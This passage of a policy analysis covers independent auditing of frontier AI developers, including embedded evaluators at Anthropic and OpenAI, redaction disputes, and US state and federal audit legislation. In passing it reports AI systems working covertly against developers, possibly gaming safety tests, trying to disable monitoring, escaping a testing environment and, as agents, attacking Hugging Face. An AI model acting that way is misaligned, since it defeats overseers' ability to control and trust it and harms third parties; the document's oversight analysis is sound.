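The two accounts partly answer different questions. A developer that wants to know whether its model can help make a virus more dangerous needs a few good biologists and a suitable version of the model. The biologists don't need board minutes, and having them inspect the company's governance would waste scarce expertise. The narrower approach is also feasible now, while half of the proposed assurance scale is not. But it lets the developer decide which questions to ask and what to do with the answers. An assessment designed to support the developer's judgement is of little help to an insurer or legislator who doubts that judgement. The Forum, like Brundage's co-authors from assessment organisations, has an interest at stake, since its members could face compulsory audits.

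Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, raises a difficulty for both accounts in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She thinks people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report results on tests of good behaviour, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. If she is right, deeper access would give auditors more evidence but not a way to interpret it, and an expert's private verdict would deserve less trust than evidence other researchers could examine.

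One response is to audit narrower claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. An evaluator with the right logs can look for exceptions to "no model has tried to disable its monitoring during internal use", whereas "our models are safe" is too vague to test. Finding one attempt would disprove the narrower claim. To support it, she would need to know that the logs were complete and that she would recognise an attempt, so some of Cotra's worry remains.

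### METR's team inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving it. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators could instead study the material and publish their conclusions.

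*Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian news report that quotes the announcement, gives the main terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. METR publishes its own assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

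METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, shows how much still depends on redaction. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, so the narrow categories evidently did not limit it there. METR freely shared its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where they have to trust its judgment. That judgment was difficult, because METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

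Redactions do not always matter much. In March 2026, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk and found five redactions. METR (2026) judged that publishing the missing passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. Readers can learn much more from an evaluator who has seen the full text and is free to comment on the gaps than from the number of redactions alone.

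Critics doubt that METR can act as a check on Anthropic. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued before the terms appeared that METR has too few staff and close ties to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The ban on vetoes answers part of the criticism, because Anthropic can't suppress a report once METR has written it. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but the comparison fails on the point SE Gyges stresses, revocable authority, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

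### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced agreements with four organisations, each on a different subject.

| Assessor | What it examines | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months |
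| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, starting in early December |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

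Goodfire's role is the furthest from an audit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it resembles contract work for OpenAI, though he welcomes the extra help. The other three assess OpenAI's safety for a public audience, and some of their access is unusual. Apollo Research, for example, will study unreleased models, model versions saved at different stages of training, and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged.

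Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions in most detail. OpenAI approves individual Transluce staff members and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. OpenAI pays for the computing but does not pay Transluce or its staff. OpenAI sees the report in advance and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. According to OpenAI's announcement, it can also ask assessors to delay publication.

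Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. If it found that an internal model deceived its users while the released one did not, the public would read only about the released model. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. The committee could act on the finding about the internal model, but nobody outside could tell whether it had.

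Assessors can also face limits on reporting what staff tell them. Under terms that Apollo Research published and Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If the biologist in the example told an assessor about her test in the spring, the assessor would need the company's confirmation or the test records before reporting it. The rule protects the company from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company a say in whether damaging testimony is published. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to describe its working conditions as essential to the agreement.

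NPR reports that many safety researchers thought the agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. Von Arx noted that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

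### Trade secrets and security

Companies have real reasons to limit what auditors see. A description of how a developer trains its models could save a competitor months of work, and stolen weights would let someone else run the model without its safeguards. Sources told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded evaluators might carry secrets to rivals (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). The parties had discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time.

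Both measures have drawbacks. An engineer may speak less freely about a manager's decision while a colleague from the company takes notes. A ban on working for two developers at once would further limit the supply of auditors in a small profession, and would stop an auditor from comparing how two companies handle the same risk.

Hackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from spring 2026. In March, attackers stole a key that gave paid access to public models and used up substantial credit. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point it had mistakenly left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it regarded both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards. An organisation that held the weights of several leading models would attract more determined attackers.

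On-site review answers much of this objection because the auditor can study the material without taking it away. METR's team uses Anthropic's laptops, and OpenAI supplies devices and workspace for Transluce. Casper and colleagues had already proposed combining such physical and technical safeguards with legal ones. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise information too sensitive for anyone outside the company to read. The auditor would then need a way to check that the summary hadn't left out anything unfavourable to the company.

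Auditors can also limit what their own colleagues know. METR (2026) describes confidentiality rules that sort information into six levels. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists they hire to break into their networks. The comparison is fair for most business records but weaker for model weights, since a rival that obtained them would have the product itself.

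These safeguards let an auditor see secrets but not publish them. A source told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. In the example, the best evidence that the model is dangerous might be a description of the training method that taught it biology. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to a regulator, and give the public a summary. That works if someone who reads the full report is willing to act. If only the company's board sees the evidence, outsiders still have to trust the company to respond.

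### Whether a legal mandate brings deeper access

The deepest known access to frontier developers has so far come from voluntary agreements, though supporters of compulsory audits might expect the law to secure access that companies would otherwise refuse. None of the audit laws described above would clearly have let an outsider spend weeks attacking a company's monitoring software. The Illinois act doesn't mention the model, and vendors resisted handing data to New York's auditors. The European AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself, but that is a regulator's investigation, not a yearly audit.

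A company may give an auditor more access when it chooses the auditor and negotiates the terms, because it can trust people it has worked with before and end the access if something goes wrong. A legislature has to write one rule for every company and every qualified auditor, including careless ones, so it has reason to be cautious about requiring developers to hand over model weights.

Voluntary audits cover only the developers that agree to them. Suppose a deep voluntary audit finds a serious fault 90 per cent of the time and a shallower compulsory audit finds it 30 per cent. The voluntary scheme finds more faults only if more than a third of the developers with serious faults volunteer, because 0.9 × ⅓ = 0.3. Four large companies took part in METR's exercise in early 2026, which is encouraging, but their willingness is little evidence about the developers that stayed away.

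A company can also give less access than it promised. Altman promised employee-like access in September, but by November one of his chosen assessors had told readers that it would not get that access. Breaking such a promise may do some harm to a company's reputation, but Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. The Illinois duty, by contrast, will recur every year regardless of the last report's findings, though the developer can change auditors.

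## Why legislatures require audits, and what makes the duty strict or weak

Since 2024, at least eight bills in California's Legislature have included a requirement that AI companies hire outside auditors. By July 2026 none had become law with that requirement intact, and the two auditing laws that Governor Newsom signed in September don't impose one either. Illinois passed its own requirement in the meantime. Legislators in both states worried about similar risks and heard similar objections, so comparing the two states helps show which forces lead to a mandate and which only create demand for one.

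### The audit clauses California dropped

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the most expensive AI models, would have required developers to hire an auditor every year from 2026. Both houses passed it with that clause, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. His veto message focused on the bill's scope rather than its audit requirement. He argued that the bill selected models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and so might give the public a false sense of security.

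The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the later attempts in its July 2026 analysis of SB 813, the bill on verification organisations.

| Bill | Who would have needed an audit | What had happened by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Developers of the most expensive models | Newsom vetoed the bill |
| SB 53 (2025) | Large frontier developers | Became law without the audit |
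| SB 243 (2025) | Operators of companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner | Became law without the audit |
| SB 503 (2025) | Developers of AI for health care | Lost the audit and awaited an Assembly vote |
| AB 1064 (2025) | Makers of companion chatbots for children | An earlier version had the audit; Newsom vetoed the bill |
| AB 1018 (2025) | Developers of software for consequential decisions about people | Kept the audit and awaited a Senate vote |
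| AB 2023 and SB 1119 (2026) | Operators of companion chatbots | Kept the audit and were still moving through the Legislature |

California's legislators removed the audit clauses from SB 53, SB 243 and SB 503 but kept the rest of each bill. They were therefore willing to regulate AI companies, but less willing to make them pay an outsider to check compliance. The clause deleted from SB 53 was much like the duty Illinois later passed. It was stricter in one respect, because the audit's results would have gone to the Attorney General, while Illinois developers need only send the state a redacted copy of the report.

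### Public incidents

Scandals involving software have rarely led legislatures to require audits, even though a scandal is the most obvious reason for them to act. The committee's analysis gives the example of American Airlines, which let other airlines use its booking program in the 1980s. An audit found that the program put American's own flights at the top of the results even when they were longer or more expensive. After Congress investigated, the government regulated that particular bias but did not require audits of algorithms in other industries. In 2020, users noticed that Twitter's tool for cropping photographs favoured white faces over Black ones, and Twitter ran its own tests and confirmed the problem.

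The Illinois audit requirement also wasn't simply a response to scandal. The state's legislature passed the bill in May 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the incident that most alarmed the public. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* makes the same point about state lawmakers generally. The year's first federal proposal to require audits of frontier developers, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, appeared in June.

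Incidents more clearly affected how hard members of Congress pushed existing proposals. In a July statement published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Representative Houchin, a Republican sponsor of a revised bill called the FRONTIER Act, said that an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that by mid-September Senators Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill.

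This pressure did not quickly produce a law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). An incident can move a bill up the agenda, but legislators still have to agree on the text.

### Distrust of companies' own reports

Alarm about AI could lead to many kinds of law, including a ban, a tax or a duty to disclose. Legislators choose an audit when they don't trust what companies disclose. *Required Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, argued that independent evaluations are a check on false claims. The Illinois act applies this reasoning by adding an outside check to disclosure rules borrowed from California and New York.

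In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups also asked the Senate for mandatory, independent audits. In its letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published (ARI, 2026), the coalition said companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. It added that voluntary transparency extends "only as far as tech companies will allow".

The White House took a voluntary approach. At the end of September, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reported that the planned agreement raised questions about enforcement. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. In December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They set no date for finishing the audits.

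The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because each company is to hire its auditor by 31 December but has until 31 January to set minimum internal standards for its safety controls. An auditor who starts on time may therefore have nothing to judge the controls against for the first month, and the company will then write the standards itself. Such a pact could forestall regulation, as the earlier model of voluntary schemes describes, if legislators decide that the companies have already dealt with the problem. It could also make a mandate easier to pass, because a company that has hired an auditor can't easily argue that none exist.

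Distrust of companies' reports explains why people ask for audits better than it explains when legislatures require them. Californians had the same reasons for distrust in 2025, when the Legislature removed the audit clause from SB 53.

### The argument that a mandate is premature

Business groups have relied mainly on an argument about the supply of auditors:

1. An audit is reliable only if the auditor applies accepted standards.
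2. It also needs qualified auditors who belong to a profession that can discipline them.
3. AI auditing has neither.
4. A law that requires AI audits is therefore premature.

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations made this case against AB 1405, the auditor registry bill, in a letter that the committee quotes. They called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". The Business Software Alliance made the same case in its own letter (BSA, 2025) and preferred that companies assess the impact of their own systems. After Illinois passed its audit requirement, Bramwell (2026) objected in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the state had ordered an audit by a profession that doesn't exist.

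The third premise is largely true. Researchers have found no consensus on method, and many of New York's bias audits contain basic errors. But an auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised without any settled science of how to test for bioweapons risk, though she needs that science to judge whether the tests were good enough. The argument is therefore stronger against requiring auditors to judge a model's safety than against requiring them to check compliance. Illinois passed a requirement to check compliance.

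Cost is a separate objection, and its force depends heavily on the size of the company. NTIA cites an estimate from a US Chamber of Commerce centre of "hundreds of thousands of dollars" per audit. A $500,000 audit would take a quarter of the yearly revenue of a hiring-software vendor that earns $2 million. For a developer that spends $1 billion on AI over three years, it would be about 0.15 per cent of one year's spending. A deep audit of a frontier developer would cost much more, but even $5 million would be only 1.5 per cent.

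### The reply that a mandate creates the profession

Supporters of mandates reply that a profession won't form until it has clients. One company told NTIA that businesses have little incentive to buy external audits unless the law or their customers demand them. TechNet, a technology trade association that co-signed the letter against AB 1405, had earlier told the agency that compulsory audits were premature. If auditors need clients before they can develop standards, and legislators wait for those standards before they require audits, a mandate will always be premature.

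A legal duty to hire auditors might matter because it helps audit firms recover their upfront spending. Suppose a firm spends $6 million on specialists before its first audit, then makes $1 million on each audit. With two voluntary clients a year, it recovers its money in three years if neither leaves. If a law requires six developers to hire an auditor every year and the firm wins half of them, it recovers its money in two. A developer that leaves the firm must still hire another auditor, so the market doesn't shrink.

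New York City's hiring law brought in auditors, as supporters of mandates would expect, but nobody checked the quality of their work. The city's experience therefore supports a mandate combined with inspection more than a mandate alone.

Business groups also opposed California's attempts to fix the shortage, which casts doubt on whether it was their real objection. BSA opposed AB 1405, which would have set rules for auditors' conduct, fearing that this bill and AB 1018 together would bypass the international bodies that write standards. In 2026, TechNet opposed SB 813, which would have created a state commission to write the missing standards, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless amended.

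Their objections had some substance. The Chamber argued that seven commissioners couldn't know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. TechNet pointed to separate proposals in Ohio and Connecticut and warned that developers could face incompatible definitions of best practice. But SB 813 was voluntary, so these groups were not just objecting to a premature duty. They also objected to California writing its own standards, because they wanted standards from international or industry bodies.

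### Duty first or infrastructure first

Illinois responded to the shortage of auditors by creating the duty in July 2026 and giving the profession until January 2028 to prepare. California decided to prepare the profession first, setting criteria for verification organisations by the same month and opening a register of auditors a year later. It postponed any duty to hire them.

The main danger in Illinois is that weak early audits become the accepted practice. The act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards" for a field that has few, so the first auditors will have a large say in what the phrase means. If they do shallow work and nobody objects, later auditors can point to it as the norm. In California, the danger is that nobody uses the audit infrastructure. Firms may not bother to seek the state's designation if no developer has to buy their services, and without audits the state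 will learn little about which criteria work. Building the infrastructure first can also lead to delay, as it did in Europe, where late standards helped persuade lawmakers to postpone the duties that depended on them.

Virginia may go further than California on audit infrastructure, since the Transparency Coalition expects Virginia's legislators to consider a bill in early 2027 to license auditors. On the evidence so far, the shortage of auditors is a good reason for a long lead time, a narrow first audit and inspection of the auditors. It is a weaker reason for not requiring audits, because Californian businesses have had few auditors to choose from throughout the years the state waited.

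### What lobbying can explain

The committee suggests that the associations' letter offers "a possible explanation" for California's failed clauses, and concludes that the main obstacle is the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards. This conclusion takes the opponents' stated reasons at face value. Companies may also dislike audits because they are expensive, reveal secrets or produce evidence for lawsuits, and a trade association has little reason to emphasize those concerns to legislators.

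The pattern of deletions is consistent with lobbying against audits in particular, but it doesn't prove that lobbying was the cause. Amendments don't include reasons, and legislators may have removed the clauses to win the governor's support or reduce costs to the state.

Lobbying can also favour a mandate, as in Illinois, where OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the bill. Trade associations speak for members with different interests, so their letters are a poor guide to what any one company wants. BSA listed OpenAI as a member when it wrote against AB 1405 in August 2025, but OpenAI supported the final version of that bill a year later. BSA's members also include EY, one of the world's largest accounting firms, which could earn fees from compulsory audits.

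Audit laws may have to be weaker to win company support. In Illinois, the developer writes the audit criteria, chooses the auditor and makes the redactions. By the time California's SB 813 passed with OpenAI's backing, its commission and standards had been removed. Three state laws are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that an audit duty passes more easily when developers control what the auditor will find.

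### How Anthropic and OpenAI came to support mandates

Anthropic expected testing to become compulsory well before it asked for a requirement. In March 2024 it wrote that eventually "some form of third-party testing will be a legal requirement", but that nobody yet knew what would be appropriate or effective. It wanted government, industry and researchers to build a trial version and learn from it. That August its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the benefits of SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

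In June 2026 Amodei called for binding rules modelled on the regulation of aircraft. In an essay the committee quotes, he proposed that a qualified third party test powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and that the government be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails to meet high standards. Anthropic published a more detailed framework alongside the essay, under which evaluators would have no financial interest in the developer, would see its most capable models and its unredacted risk report, and would publish their own review. Anthropic also suggested that the government explore licensing evaluators and arrange pooled funding for them.

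OpenAI moved further toward supporting a federal mandate. In comments NTIA cited in 2024, the company said voluntary commitments should be enough for matters such as testing before release. It opposed SB 1047 that August, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. On 15 September 2026, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, backed parts of the FRONTIER Act at a meeting with lawmakers. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first support for a federal mandate of this kind.

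One reading is that both companies changed their minds and asked for binding rules because the risks had grown and the evidence of danger was stronger. Amodei said that dangers he had once described in the abstract were now "clearly here", and by September OpenAI had its own serious incidents to explain.

Companies may instead support audit mandates out of self-interest. A company that already pays for outside tests may want its rivals to have to do the same. Suppose one developer delays each release by three weeks for testing while its closest competitor doesn't. A mandate would add almost no work for the first developer and remove the second's head start. A company might also prefer one federal law to many state laws, or hope that a mild audit duty will prevent a stricter licensing system.

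These bills give little support to a common version of the charge, that big companies want audits in order to crush start-ups. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 reserved its heaviest duties for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that this tier covers roughly five companies. The tier's rules would bind the leaders' closest rivals but not small competitors.

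A cautious company and a calculating one would both want a mandate that binds a reckless rival, so support for a mandate can't alone distinguish the two motives. A company's position on the clauses that reduce its own control would be better evidence. A company motivated by risk should accept an auditor it didn't choose, a regulator that can stop its own model, and state laws that are stricter than the federal one. It should also ask for as much in its private drafts as in its public essays.

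In October 2026, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), evaluators would certify themselves and the government could never set standards for them. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. The draft would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, predicted that auditors would compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available".

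The draft is hard to reconcile with Amodei's comparison to aircraft, because the American aviation regulator doesn't need a court's permission to keep an unsafe aeroplane out of service. This counts in favour of the view that Anthropic was acting out of self-interest. But Hashim also found the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act on company security, failures to contain a model and automated AI research, and a purely self-interested company would have had less reason to include those stronger provisions. Hashim and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz suggest a narrower motive, that after its conflicts with the Trump administration Anthropic feared giving officials a power they might use against it. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms. The company's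 next draft should therefore be better evidence of its motives than this reply.

OpenAI's position is harder to test because it endorsed only parts of a bill. If OpenAI supports the revised version, which no longer overrides stronger state laws, that would suggest escaping those laws was not its main aim.

### States push Congress, and Congress threatens the states

State laws give federal drafters a text to copy, and they give companies a reason to want a federal law that replaces the state ones. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 shows both effects. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a yearly compliance audit on much the same terms as the Illinois act, including its rules on the auditor's competence and financial interests. But according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would have displaced closely related state laws, including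 the Illinois act.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors wanted a national framework (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Developers would then answer to one set of rules, and one state's legislature could not set policy for the country. However, states can act while Congress is stuck, and a federal law that replaces theirs may be weaker or slow to change.

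Opposition came from allies of both parties. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called a federal override a "non-starter" in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the July version for displacing state safeguards.

The override of state law shrank as the text developed. The Great American AI Act draft would have displaced any state law aimed specifically at developing AI models, but only for three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. In some respects the draft's own rules were tougher than the states'. For example, FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an event could count as a critical safety incident even if it caused no actual harm. The July bill limited the override to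 catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. That change won the support of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. By December, none of the three main bills displaced stronger state laws.

The states gained bargaining power by acting first. In June, a federal law could offer companies relief from state rules in return for accepting audits. Without an override of those rules, a federal law would add its own duty to the Illinois one, which gives companies less reason to support it.

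### How the federal proposals differ

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares bills that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ on who examines a model and how much power the government has before something goes wrong.

| Proposal | Who examines the developer or model | Who may block a model | Stronger state laws |
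|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Private verifiers with a federal licence | A court, at an attorney general's request | Displaced for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Private verifiers with a federal licence for the largest developers; unlicensed auditors check compliance | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Displaced on catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Private evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Displaced on frontier AI |
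| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Private verifiers | The government | Survive |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | The government, whose approval a developer needs before release | Survive |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | Survive |

The July FRONTIER Act is the most useful comparison with Illinois because it required two kinds of examination. An ordinary auditor would check whether a large developer followed its framework. For the largest developers, a licensed verifier would also judge whether the framework was good enough. The verifier could criticise the hypothetical developer that tested its model for bioweapons risk by counting refusals, even if the developer had kept every promise it made. The Act's penalties were also much heavier, at up to $30 million for a violation lasting 30 days, compared with a limit of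 $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

The Commerce Department would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the flaw and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This raises the penalty for a lenient report in the earlier calculation of an auditor's incentives.

The standard verifiers would apply is less convincing. The bill treated protection against catastrophe as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its remaining risk. A verifier could therefore accept a model with a 1 per cent chance of contributing to 1,000 deaths, or ten expected deaths, if she believed it would save more than ten lives by speeding up medical research. Experts on biological weapons have no special skill in making forecasts about medical progress, and developers have a strong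 incentive to supply optimistic ones.

Supporters of private verifiers argue that these firms can keep up with the technology, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes them as more agile than a federal regulator. FAI, a Washington think tank, likes that Congress would not have to write technical standards into law. Fathom, the organisation behind California's SB 813, wants a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". Such a market is a reasonable answer to Bullock's fear of a race to the bottom only if the government actually withdraws licences. If it rarely does so, competition would favour the least demanding firm, as it did among Gujarat's pollution auditors.

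Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, don't depend on the developer for fees or repeat business. But they don't solve the shortage of specialists, since the government would have to recruit from the same few hundred people as everyone else. To address this, the Great American AI Act draft authorised $100 million a year for a federal AI testing centre and let it pay experts above the normal federal scale.

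None of the federal bills was close to passing in early December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action on the July version after the House referred it to committee the day it was introduced. Representative Obernolte, the Republican who introduced that version, had not formally joined the revised one. Of the three current proposals, only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican backer. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

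Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act quickly, state requirements would take effect first, because most of the act's measures would begin 18 months after passage. If it passed in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, six months after the Illinois audit duty.

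## Who answers for harm: liability, publicity and the meaning of a passed audit

A legislature that requires audits still has to decide who will act on the results, and how much a passed audit should count in court if the system later harms someone. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, published a definition of accountability in 2007 that helps to separate these questions. He treats accountability as a relationship between an actor, here the company, and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or the public. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

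An audit contributes to accountability mainly by supplying an explanation. The auditor questions the company and reports a conclusion, but she can't fine it, order it to change a model or compensate the people it harmed. In Gujarat, honestly reported pollution readings changed a plant's behaviour mainly where its operators expected the regulator to act on them.

| Audit | Possible forum | What the forum learns | What the forum can do |
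|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Certification body | What the company's records and staff reveal | Suspend or withdraw the certificate |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Customers | That the company holds a certificate | Buy elsewhere |
| New York City's bias audit | The city's regulator | The posted ratios | Fine an employer that has no audit, but not one with a low ratio |
| Illinois's yearly audit | Attorney general | A redacted report | Sue over a violation |
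| European self-assessment of a hiring tool | National authority | The technical documentation, if it asks | Order changes, impose a fine or take the tool off the market |

For a voluntary certificate, the certification body comes closest to a complete forum, but the company hires it and can replace it. A legal mandate can add a public authority that the company can't dismiss. None of these forums directly represents a rejected applicant. To get compensation, she would normally have to sue, and the company might then cite its audit in its defence.

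### How much weight an audit has in court

A law can give an audit or a standard no legal effect, treat it as evidence of reasonable care, presume compliance from it, or make it a full safe harbour.

Colorado has moved towards giving standards no effect. Its 2024 AI Act expected companies to consider frameworks such as NIST's or ISO/IEC 42001 when writing their risk-management policies. The state never implemented that act (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026) and replaced it in May 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new law drops the duty of care, the risk-management rules and the impact assessments. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires notices, explanations and human review instead. It gives no credit for following NIST's framework, and full compliance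 with the new law is no defence to a claim under another law.

Under the enacted text of California's SB 813, as reproduced by GovBuddy, the fact that a company had an audit under a state-identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that its AI caused harm. The 2025 version of the bill would have given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits.

Under this wording, a developer can cite the audit to show that it took care, and an injured person can cite the same audit if the developer ignored the auditor's warning about the fault. Another clause prevents a court from holding a company liable solely because it didn't follow one of these standards, so skipping the voluntary audit isn't enough by itself to make a developer liable.

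In Europe, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, so anyone who disputes this has to prove otherwise. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare a legal presumption to the starting assumption of a statistical test, which stands until the data make it implausible. In the earlier example, a hiring tool advances 200 of 400 men and 120 of 300 women. If the tool treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1 per cent of the time, so the women have strong evidence against the assumption of equal treatment.

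Suppose a smaller employer's tool advances 20 of 40 men and 12 of 30 women. The impact ratio is still 0.8, but chance would produce a gap this large about 40 per cent of the time. Neither side can prove much from these figures, so whoever has the burden of proof is likely to lose, which is why a presumption matters most when data are scarce.

Under the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, a court starts by assuming that every defendant used reasonable care, whether or not the company has been audited.

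Under the Texas act, a company escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through testing, outside feedback or state guidelines. It also escapes liability if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. Following a framework therefore helps only a company whose internal review finds the problem. This is narrower than the summary by Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, which describes a safe harbour for any company that substantially complies with NIST's framework or a similar standard. This protection doesn't require the company to fix what it finds, though a separate rule lets a company avoid a lawsuit by curing a violation within 60 days of the attorney general's notice.

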